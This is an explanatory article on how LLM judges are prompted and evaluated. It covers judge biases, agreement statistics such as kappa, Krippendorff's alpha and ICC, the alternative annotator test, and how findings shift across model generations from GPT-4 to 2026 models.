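# How reliable prompting techniques for LLM judges are, and how that changes from one model generation to the next

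## What an LLM judge is and what its prompt contains

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, classifies or compares outputs, usually those of another language model. Developers use LLM judges to test chatbots, and researchers use them to rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. The method, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human raters handle open-ended answers well but are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics are crude. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an output's wording with that of a reference answer, which works badly when many differently worded answers would be good.

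Researchers have no agreed way to build such a judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, note that researchers typically pick the prompt, the rating scale and the model by intuition. They also cite a survey of the language-generation literature in which fewer than 8% of studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

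### The parts of a judge prompt

The prompt is the text that the judge receives. It can have up to eight parts, and this invented example contains all of them:

```
Task: Grade one answer from a public library's help chatbot.
Rubric: Consider only whether the facts are right. Ignore length and tone.
Scale: 1 = main fact wrong; 2 = main fact right, a detail wrong;
       3 = everything right.
Example: A patron asked when the library closes on Fridays (correct: 6 pm).
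         The chatbot wrote "At 8 pm." Score: 1.
Reasoning: First list each factual claim and check it against the reference.
Reference answer: Seven days, with one renewal.
Item: A patron asked how long a DVD loan lasts.
      The chatbot wrote "A week, and you can renew it twice."
Output format: End with one line of JSON: {"score": <1, 2 or 3>}
```

The right score here is 2 because the loan period is correct but the number of renewals is wrong. Four parts of the prompt are hard to omit: the task, the item, the scale and the output format. The rubric lists the criteria and, in many prompts, also describes what each score means. The other three parts are optional. A reference answer shows the judge an answer known to be correct. Graded examples are called in-context examples, and including them is called few-shot prompting. Telling the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict is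 called chain-of-thought prompting.

Real prompts vary widely in how much of this they include. The shortest one that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested is two sentences long, with a request to rate a sentence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive) and a line specifying the JSON format. Their longest prompt is for deciding whether an answer to a difficult exam question is correct. It has a list of principles (accept algebraically equivalent forms, fail the whole answer if any required part is wrong), a five-step procedure, 14 worked examples and a reminder of the task at the end.

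The prompt sets an output format so that a program can extract the verdict from the judge's reply, but this extraction can fail. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the small open model Vicuna-13B was the judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies broke the format, depending on the prompt. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), two judges debated each verdict, and the program recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. The researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the large effect they measured came from the debate.

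### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based judging

A pointwise judge receives a question and one answer, and gives the answer a score or a label such as pass or fail. A pairwise judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines a pairwise judge as a function that maps an instruction i and two responses, r_m and r_n, to a choice of m or n.

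The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging depends on what the verdict is for. Pairwise judging dominates when collecting preference data to train models, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while rubric-based grading and feedback to students need the absolute scores that pointwise judging gives. Pairwise judging also takes more verdicts. Comparing n systems with each other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so 6 systems need 15 and 20 systems need 190, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number. Pointwise judging needs only n verdicts per question. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

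Reference-based judging adds a known good answer to either format. The judge then checks whether an answer matches the reference, which is usually easier than working out whether the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this method particularly for factual tasks on which the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. A reference is less useful for a travel blog post or advice, where a good answer need not resemble it.

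### The 2023 MT-Bench study

LLMs were already being used as judges before Zheng and colleagues published the study that made the method standard. In March 2023, a group that included several of the same researchers published a blog post in which GPT-4 graded chatbots, and other teams were trying similar things that spring. Zheng and colleagues then systematically compared LLM judges with human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 and other LLM judges compared six models' answers in pairs, as did 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. A second data set came from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

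The standard pairwise prompt listed six factors for the judge to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It also included instructions to give a short explanation before the verdict and not to favor an answer because of its position, length or the name of the assistant.

Agreement in this study is the probability that a judge and a randomly chosen human give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The figures below are for the first turn of MT-Bench, and those for the second turn are similar.

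| Comparison | Ties included (chance: 33%) | Ties excluded (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with humans, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Humans with each other, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 with humans, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The well-known 85% excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that flipped as a tie, so the right-hand column leaves out the cases in which the order of the answers decided the outcome, and includes only 859 of 1,343 votes. The comparison with humans also slightly overstates how well the judge does. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues pointed this out and calculated an upper bound, the agreement of individual humans with the human majority: 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 was fairly close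 to the second figure and well short of the first. Agreement also depended on the models being compared, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

The study named four weaknesses:

- **Position bias** is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Given pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.
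- **Verbosity bias** is a preference for longer answers. The test padded 23 answers with a rephrased copy of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, GPT-4 9%.
- **Self-enhancement bias** is a preference for the judge's own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25%, but the data were too thin to establish the bias.
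- **Weak grading of mathematics** appeared even on problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, because the answers on display misled it. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given its own earlier solution as a reference.

These results come from models that have long since been replaced. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 and found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for every judge), though several still had a clear position bias. The length result may be partly due to how length bias was measured. Yang and colleagues used a test closer to the one from 2023, padding answers with irrelevant text. They still found a verbosity bias of roughly 0.13 in MiniMax's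 M2 models, compared with 0.547 for the smallest judge they tried.

### Agreement, consistency and bias

Suppose a judge marks ten chatbot answers as pass or fail, and human experts have already passed six and failed four. The judge passes every answer longer than 50 words. Eight answers are that long, and the experts passed five of them and failed three. They passed one of the two shorter answers and failed the other. The judge returns the same ten verdicts on all five runs.

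This judge has perfect *consistency*, meaning that it gives the same verdicts when run again on the same items. Its *agreement*, the match with the human labels, is only 6 out of 10, so testing it only by rerunning it would miss its errors. Those errors show a *bias* toward long answers. The judge is also lenient, since it wrongly passes three answers and wrongly fails only one.

Real judges come close to this. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, and its agreement with verified answers on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs labeled for correctness, was the third lowest. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of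 items and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, yet Qwen's scores were closer to those of human raters. The gap was widest on mathematics, where the correlation with human scores was 0.506 for Qwen and 0.026 for LLaMA.

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs does not remove its bias. The score on one run can be written as the item's true quality, plus a bias b, plus random noise with variance σ². Averaging k independent runs reduces the noise variance to σ²/k but leaves b unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, found that the judges' scores were precise but wrong in a direction particular to each judge.

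Removing a judge's known biases is not enough to make it useful either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer welded to one reading, which no irrelevant influence can disturb. A useful judge's verdict must change when the quality changes, but not when only the length or the order does.

### Temperature, reasoning models and reasoning effort

Some of a judge's inconsistency comes from a setting called *temperature*. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score z and chooses a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If "pass" scores one point higher than "fail" and these are the only candidates, the model picks "pass" 73% of the time at T = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at T = 0.1. At T = 0, it takes the highest-scoring token.

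Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, which ran its judges at 0.7, the temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs. Lowering the temperature made these judges more consistent, though only one of the eleven became fully deterministic at 0. The average severity of their scores barely changed, moving by at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

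A *reasoning model* is trained to reason at length before it answers, without being instructed to in the prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model first generates from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but cannot see. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much the model reasons, on a scale that can run from "none" to "max". If a judge's reasoning uses up the token limit, its reply can end before it gives a verdict. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with.

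The old advice to run a judge at temperature 0 no longer applies to many current models, because they don't let users control temperature. Reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude has ignored the setting since Opus 4.7.

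### Four generations of judges

The evidence on prompting techniques covers roughly four generations.

| Generation | Typical judges | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 era | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 | Only if the prompt requests it |
| 2024, GPT-4o era | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B | Only if the prompt requests it |
| Late 2024 and 2025, first widely used reasoning models | o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Built in |
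| 2026 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Built in; adjustable, and on some models impossible to switch off |

A paper's date does not reliably indicate which generation of models it tested. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* appeared in September 2026, but both of its judges date from 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which companies can now use as judges, are newer than any model in the judge studies described so far.

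The simplest reason a prompting result may not carry over from one model generation to the next is that the technique may fix a weakness newer models lack. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o got only 56.57% of pairs right with an elaborate prompt that had it write its own reference answer first. In 2026, Norman and colleagues gave all their judges the same pairwise prompt on that benchmark. GPT-4o matched 66.7% of the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%, which leaves very little room for a more elaborate prompt to improve the newer model's result. The two GPT-4o figures are not comparable because the studies used different scoring rules.

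Some earlier comparisons can't be repeated on newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the effort setting "none", so an experiment on that model can't compare a judge with reasoning to the same judge without it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction for that model, and also states that developers can no longer force it to reply through a predefined function, a common way of getting a judge's verdict in a fixed format.

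Default settings can also change from one model to the next, even if the prompt stays the same. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists the default effort as "medium" for OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 and "none" for GPT-5.1, so a request that omits the setting produces reasoning on the earlier models but not on GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same setting. Anthropic advises developers to repeat their effort tests rather than carry a setting over.

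Published results on the newest models also differ in whether built-in reasoning was on, so two studies of "2026 models" can describe quite different judges. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning, partly to stop it from cutting off verdicts, and they make no claim about the same models with it switched on. Vaugrante and Hagendorff left it on, at low or medium effort.

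## Testing a judge against human labels

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who graded the same items. They draw a sample, collect several human labels per item, and measure how closely the people agree with each other and how closely the judge agrees with them. Without measuring human agreement, they can't tell whether a judge that matches 70% of the human labels is doing poorly or about as well as the task allows.

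### Drawing the sample and collecting labels

The developer should draw the sample at random from the items the judge will grade in use. For the library chatbot, that means answers to patrons' real questions rather than to questions the developer made up. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain about five bad ones, too few to show whether the judge catches them. The developer can add more bad answers, but should then report results for good and bad answers separately, because the mix affects every measure below. The final test should exclude any items the developer used to adjust the prompt.

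Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three annotators (people who label items), preferably experts, and 50 to 100 items. With only two annotators, there is no majority when they disagree. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models that used Gemini models as judges, includes a small test of this kind. Three graduate students labeled 50 items for each of two tasks, following the same instructions as the judge. In the pairwise task, the answers appeared in random order and the students did not know which method had produced each one.

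Annotators should also not see the judge's verdict before they decide. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's judgment when it differed from theirs. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but labels collected this way would overstate the judge's agreement with people.

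### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that humans pass 80 of 100 answers and the judge passes 85, with 75 passed by both.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Humans fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

*Raw agreement*, written p_o, is the share of items on which the two labels match. Here it is 85%. Much of this could occur by chance, since both sides pass most answers. If the judge handed out its 85 passes at random, both sides would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the answers and both would fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so chance agreement, p_e, is 71%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

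```
kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge passes half of the 20 answers that humans failed, and the kappa of 0.48 reflects this weakness. A judge that passed everything would reach 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If chance agreement were 50%, as when each side passes half of the answers, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, provides an extreme case. One standard way of loading it always puts the better answer first. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, so kappa is 0 even for an excellent judge. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the answers to get a usable kappa.

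A kappa estimated from a small sample is very uncertain. Its standard error is roughly √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), where n is the number of items. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.72 for kappa, compared with 78% to 92% for raw agreement. Halving the width of either interval takes four times as many items.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with disagreement instead:

```
alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e
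```

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels. With two raters and unordered categories, it is almost the same as kappa, and in the example both are 0.48.

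The *absolute-agreement ICC* (intraclass correlation) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from raters being harsher or milder or from random error. For n items, each scored by the same k raters, the formula for the reliability of a single rater is:

```
ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) /
      (MS_items + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k / n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))
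```

The MS terms are the mean squares from a two-way analysis of variance. Suppose that humans score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but the ICC is only 0.56 because the judge scores every answer two points higher than the humans do. That difference matters if answers need a certain score to pass, but correlation is enough if only the ranking matters.

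Kappa is the simplest choice for comparing one judge's pass/fail labels or pairwise verdicts with one set of human labels. ICC suits scores. Alpha works for all three and is convenient when different people labeled different items.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs, some of which measured repeatability and position bias. They used one pairwise prompt and temperature 0 throughout. The benchmarks were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human votes), JudgeBench (350 pairs) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs). They suppressed the judges' built-in reasoning only partly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, and the configuration table lists no suppression for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7.

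On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance agreement explains less than half of the gap. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap apparently arises because the two measures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement excludes every comparison that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, since the paper describes a three-way label set.

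If kappa is 0.48 and chance agreement is one third, raw agreement with ties included must be about 65%, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in the 2023 study. Including ties therefore lowers the figure by about 20 points, from 85% to 65%, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17, to 0.48.

The other two benchmarks, whose labels have no ties, support this explanation. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and the gap between raw agreement and kappa should equal 1 minus raw agreement. The table applies that rule to the average of the 21 judges.

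| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap predicted from chance alone | Actual average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Only MT-Bench is far from the prediction. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. In the pass/fail example, lopsided pass rates raised it from 50% to 71%. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, provided both figures cover the same items.

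Measured by kappa, the better judges on MT-Bench agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, so a kappa of 0.48 doesn't mean that a judge is weak. Calderon and colleagues measured agreement between human experts on a sample from the same benchmark and found a raw agreement of 66% and a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.49.

The judges' ranks changed sharply between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th of 21 on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

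One reason is that MT-Bench barely separates the judges. Adjacent judges in the ranking differ by less than one point of kappa on average, while sampling error alone is about 1.5 points. These small gaps also hide most of the progress between GPT releases. On JudgeBench, by contrast, kappa ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. Another reason is that MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is correct. Llama 3.3 70B evidently predicts preferences much better than it detects errors. A good rank on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on a different task.

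Judges can also match benchmark labels for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length, matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Across five public sets of labels, they matched 55% to 67%. On RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

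Kappa and raw agreement have no natural pass mark. The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, instead compares the judge with individual annotators, to see whether it matches the rest of the group about as well as they do. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out. (For numerical scores, use the root-mean-square difference instead.)
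3. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Draws count toward both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
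5. Repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
6. The winning rate is the share of people whom the judge beat. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose three people label an answer pass, pass and fail, and the judge labels it pass. If we leave out the third person, the judge agrees with both of the remaining people and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge wins. If we leave out the first person instead, the judge and that person each agree with one of the remaining two, so they draw.

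To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average ρ_f over all the annotators. This average varies more smoothly than the winning rate, which can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with three annotators.

Whether a judge passes can depend on the choice of ε. With ε at 0.2, a judge with a ρ_f of 0.75 can beat an expert with a ρ_h of 0.90. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose ε before seeing the results.

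The main experiment tested six models on up to ten datasets, using prompts without examples. The tasks included comparing chatbots, rating summaries and examining images of skin lesions.

| Judge | Datasets passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 of 8 |

All six passed when estimating star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of summaries rated on four qualities.

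A second experiment compared four prompting techniques on five of the datasets, with the GPT and Gemini models as judges. Each result is an average over 100 random draws of three annotators and 100 items. The ensembles took a majority vote across several models and prompts.

| Technique | Combinations of judge and dataset with an average winning rate of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1 of 20 |
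| Four in-context examples | 5 of 20 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0 of 20 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 15 |

Examples helped most on SummEval because they showed the models how human raters used that dataset's scale. The raters gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, while most of the models did so only about 30% of the time. On other datasets, examples helped less and sometimes hurt, as when GPT-4o's winning rate fell from 0.55 to 0.03 on a dataset about emotional support for queer youth. Chain-of-thought prompting made performance worse in 45% of cases.

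### The test on newer judges

The alt-test requires the same people to label many of the same items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which was too little data per person for a meaningful winning rate. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the replacement lowers Krippendorff's alpha by less than 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). For example, if human alpha is 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

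The researchers could check the new test against known correct labels on one image dataset. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

They then ran 18 judges on 20 datasets, covering 201 judge-dataset combinations. The judges included Gemini 3.1 Pro, two GPT-5.6 models and 11 small open models. The basic prompt passed in 37.3% of combinations, five in-context examples and chain-of-thought prompting each in 35.3%, and a majority vote over the three prompts in 41.3%. Examples showed no overall advantage, unlike in the 2025 study, but the test and most of the datasets also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the newer models alone. The effect of examples also varied by judge. They raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 65% of datasets to 80% but lowered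 GPT-5.6 Luna's from 41% to 29%.

When each judge used its best technique for each dataset, the overall pass rate rose to 47.3%. That figure is optimistic, because choosing the technique after the test gives a judge several chances to pass. The same problem affects *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading of student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test for 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 results were passes. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some of the successful combinations may have passed by chance. A developer who picks the best of many prompts should confirm the choice on new items.

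Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the prompt. All the text judges Omar and colleagues tested passed on restaurant star ratings, but none passed on rating how lonely a writer was, even though people agreed very closely with each other on that task (alpha 0.90).

### When humans disagree

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can match human labels. If five people split three to two on every item, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time.

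The developer should first find out why people disagree. Calderon and colleagues list untrained annotators, unclear guidelines and subjective tasks as possible causes. One check is to have the annotators discuss the items they disagreed on, rewrite the rubric, and label a new sample. If agreement rises, the instructions were probably much of the problem. If it does not, the developer should keep every individual label instead of only the majority vote, and report the agreement among humans next to the judge's agreement with them. When one expert's opinion defines the right answer, a variant of the alt-test measures whether the judge matches that expert better than less qualified people do.

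Passing a test means little when human agreement is very low, because the labels contain almost no shared opinion for a judge to match. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that gave random labels sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above. They recommend testing only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their real datasets fall below that threshold, including preferences between AI-generated videos (0.04) and between synthetic voices (0.01). The alt-test has a similar weakness when there are many categories and the annotators are unreliable, because the judge and the left-out annotator often both match none of the other annotators, and the test counts ties in the judge's favor.

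Some disagreement reflects real differences between groups of people, which a majority vote hides. Omar and colleagues tested judges on a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when tested against everyone's labels combined. When they were tested separately against 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only for the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed for that group and two others. This is weak evidence that the judges are biased, because all the failures were narrow and each judge had 13 chances to fail. A developer who needs a judge to reflect particular groups should choose the groups in advance and collect at least three labels per item from each.

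## Testing whether a judge repeats itself and ignores irrelevant changes

Some useful tests need no human labels. The developer reruns the judge on the same items, either unchanged or with a change that should not matter, and counts how often the verdict differs.

| Test | What the developer changes | What it can reveal | Minimum runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Random variation | 3 |
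| Order swap (pairwise judges only) | Which answer comes first | Position bias | 2, one in each order |
| Prompt paraphrase | The wording of the judge's instructions | Dependence on particular words | 1 for each wording |
| Format or length change | The layout or length of the answer | Preferences for style or length | 1 for each version |

The reruns come first because they supply the baseline for the other tests. If 10% of verdicts change when the input stays the same and 12% change after a paraphrase, the 12% is mostly noise.

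### Rerunning the same prompt

The developer sends the judge the same prompt at least three times, with caching off so the service can't return a stored reply. The judge's *test-retest reliability* is how closely the runs match.

Three runs are enough to measure how often a judge contradicts itself overall. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried up to ten runs and found no significant difference. But three runs are too few to identify the individual items on which a judge is unstable. If a judge gives its less common verdict 10% of the time on an item, there is only a 27% chance that three runs will include both verdicts, and a 65% chance that ten runs will.

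Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, SummEval and SummaC, at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) and its accuracy on SummaC, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
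|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. On SummEval, DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their ratings well for coherence and consistency but very poorly for fluency. Adding ten examples, chain-of-thought prompting or both barely changed repeatability on SummaC, where the alphas moved by at most 0.015.

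A common remedy is to turn sampling off. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends temperature 0 for maximum consistency. This hides the judge's uncertainty without removing it, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) warned that a single reply can still be misleading under deterministic settings. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off also makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is thin, since the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. Taking a majority vote has a clearer benefit, at 1.2 to 2.5 points, but triples the cost.

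Newer judges look far more repeatable. Norman and colleagues report test-retest reliability between 0.888 and 0.992 on MT-Bench for 17 of their judges, from three to five runs at temperature 0. Part of the contrast with *Rating Roulette* comes from the measure. Norman and colleagues describe their figures as Krippendorff's alpha, but the figures match raw agreement. For example, MiniMax M2.7 was run three times, and on average 94.3% of its verdicts matched the majority verdict. That implies one run dissented on about 17% of items, so about 89% of all pairs of runs agreed, which is the reported 0.888. A true alpha would be about 0.8.

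Even MiniMax M2.7, the least repeatable of the 17, gave the same verdict three times on about 83% of items, well above Qwen3-32B's 61.3%. The lower temperature may explain much of that improvement. Many current models no longer accept a temperature setting, so a developer should rerun the judge with the settings they plan to use.

### Swapping the order of two answers

A pairwise judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. The *position flip rate* is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Norman and colleagues also calculate position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where P(A wins) is how often the answer in the first position wins across both orders.

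These measures can differ widely. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and contradicts itself on 20 of them. If it chooses whichever answer comes first on all 20, the first position wins 120 of 200 verdicts, so the flip rate is 0.20 and the bias is 0.10. If it chooses whichever answer comes first on ten of those pairs and whichever comes second on the other ten, the flip rate is still 0.20 but the bias is 0.

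| Judge, on MT-Bench | Test-retest reliability | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.137 | 0.013 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.181 | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 have similar flip rates for different reasons. Qwen changed its verdict on less than 1% of identical reruns, so nearly all its flips came from the order of the answers. MiniMax changed its verdict on about 11% of identical reruns, so much of its flip rate may be noise. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would help MiniMax but not Qwen. A developer using Qwen would have to run each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

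Without ties, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, as in the example above, but the reported bias for Qwen and both Gemini models does. Ties may explain this. If order has no effect but a judge calls 20% of pairs a tie, the first position wins only about 40% of the time, which produces a "bias" of 0.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each position avoids this. Qwen is clearly sensitive to order, because it also had the highest flip rate of the 17 judges, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had only the sixth highest.

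Flip rates also depend on the items being judged. The average rose from 0.099 on MT-Bench to 0.173 on JudgeBench, where errors are harder to spot. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.127 to 0.380, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 0.02. A developer who tests only easy pairs could therefore miss most of the flips.

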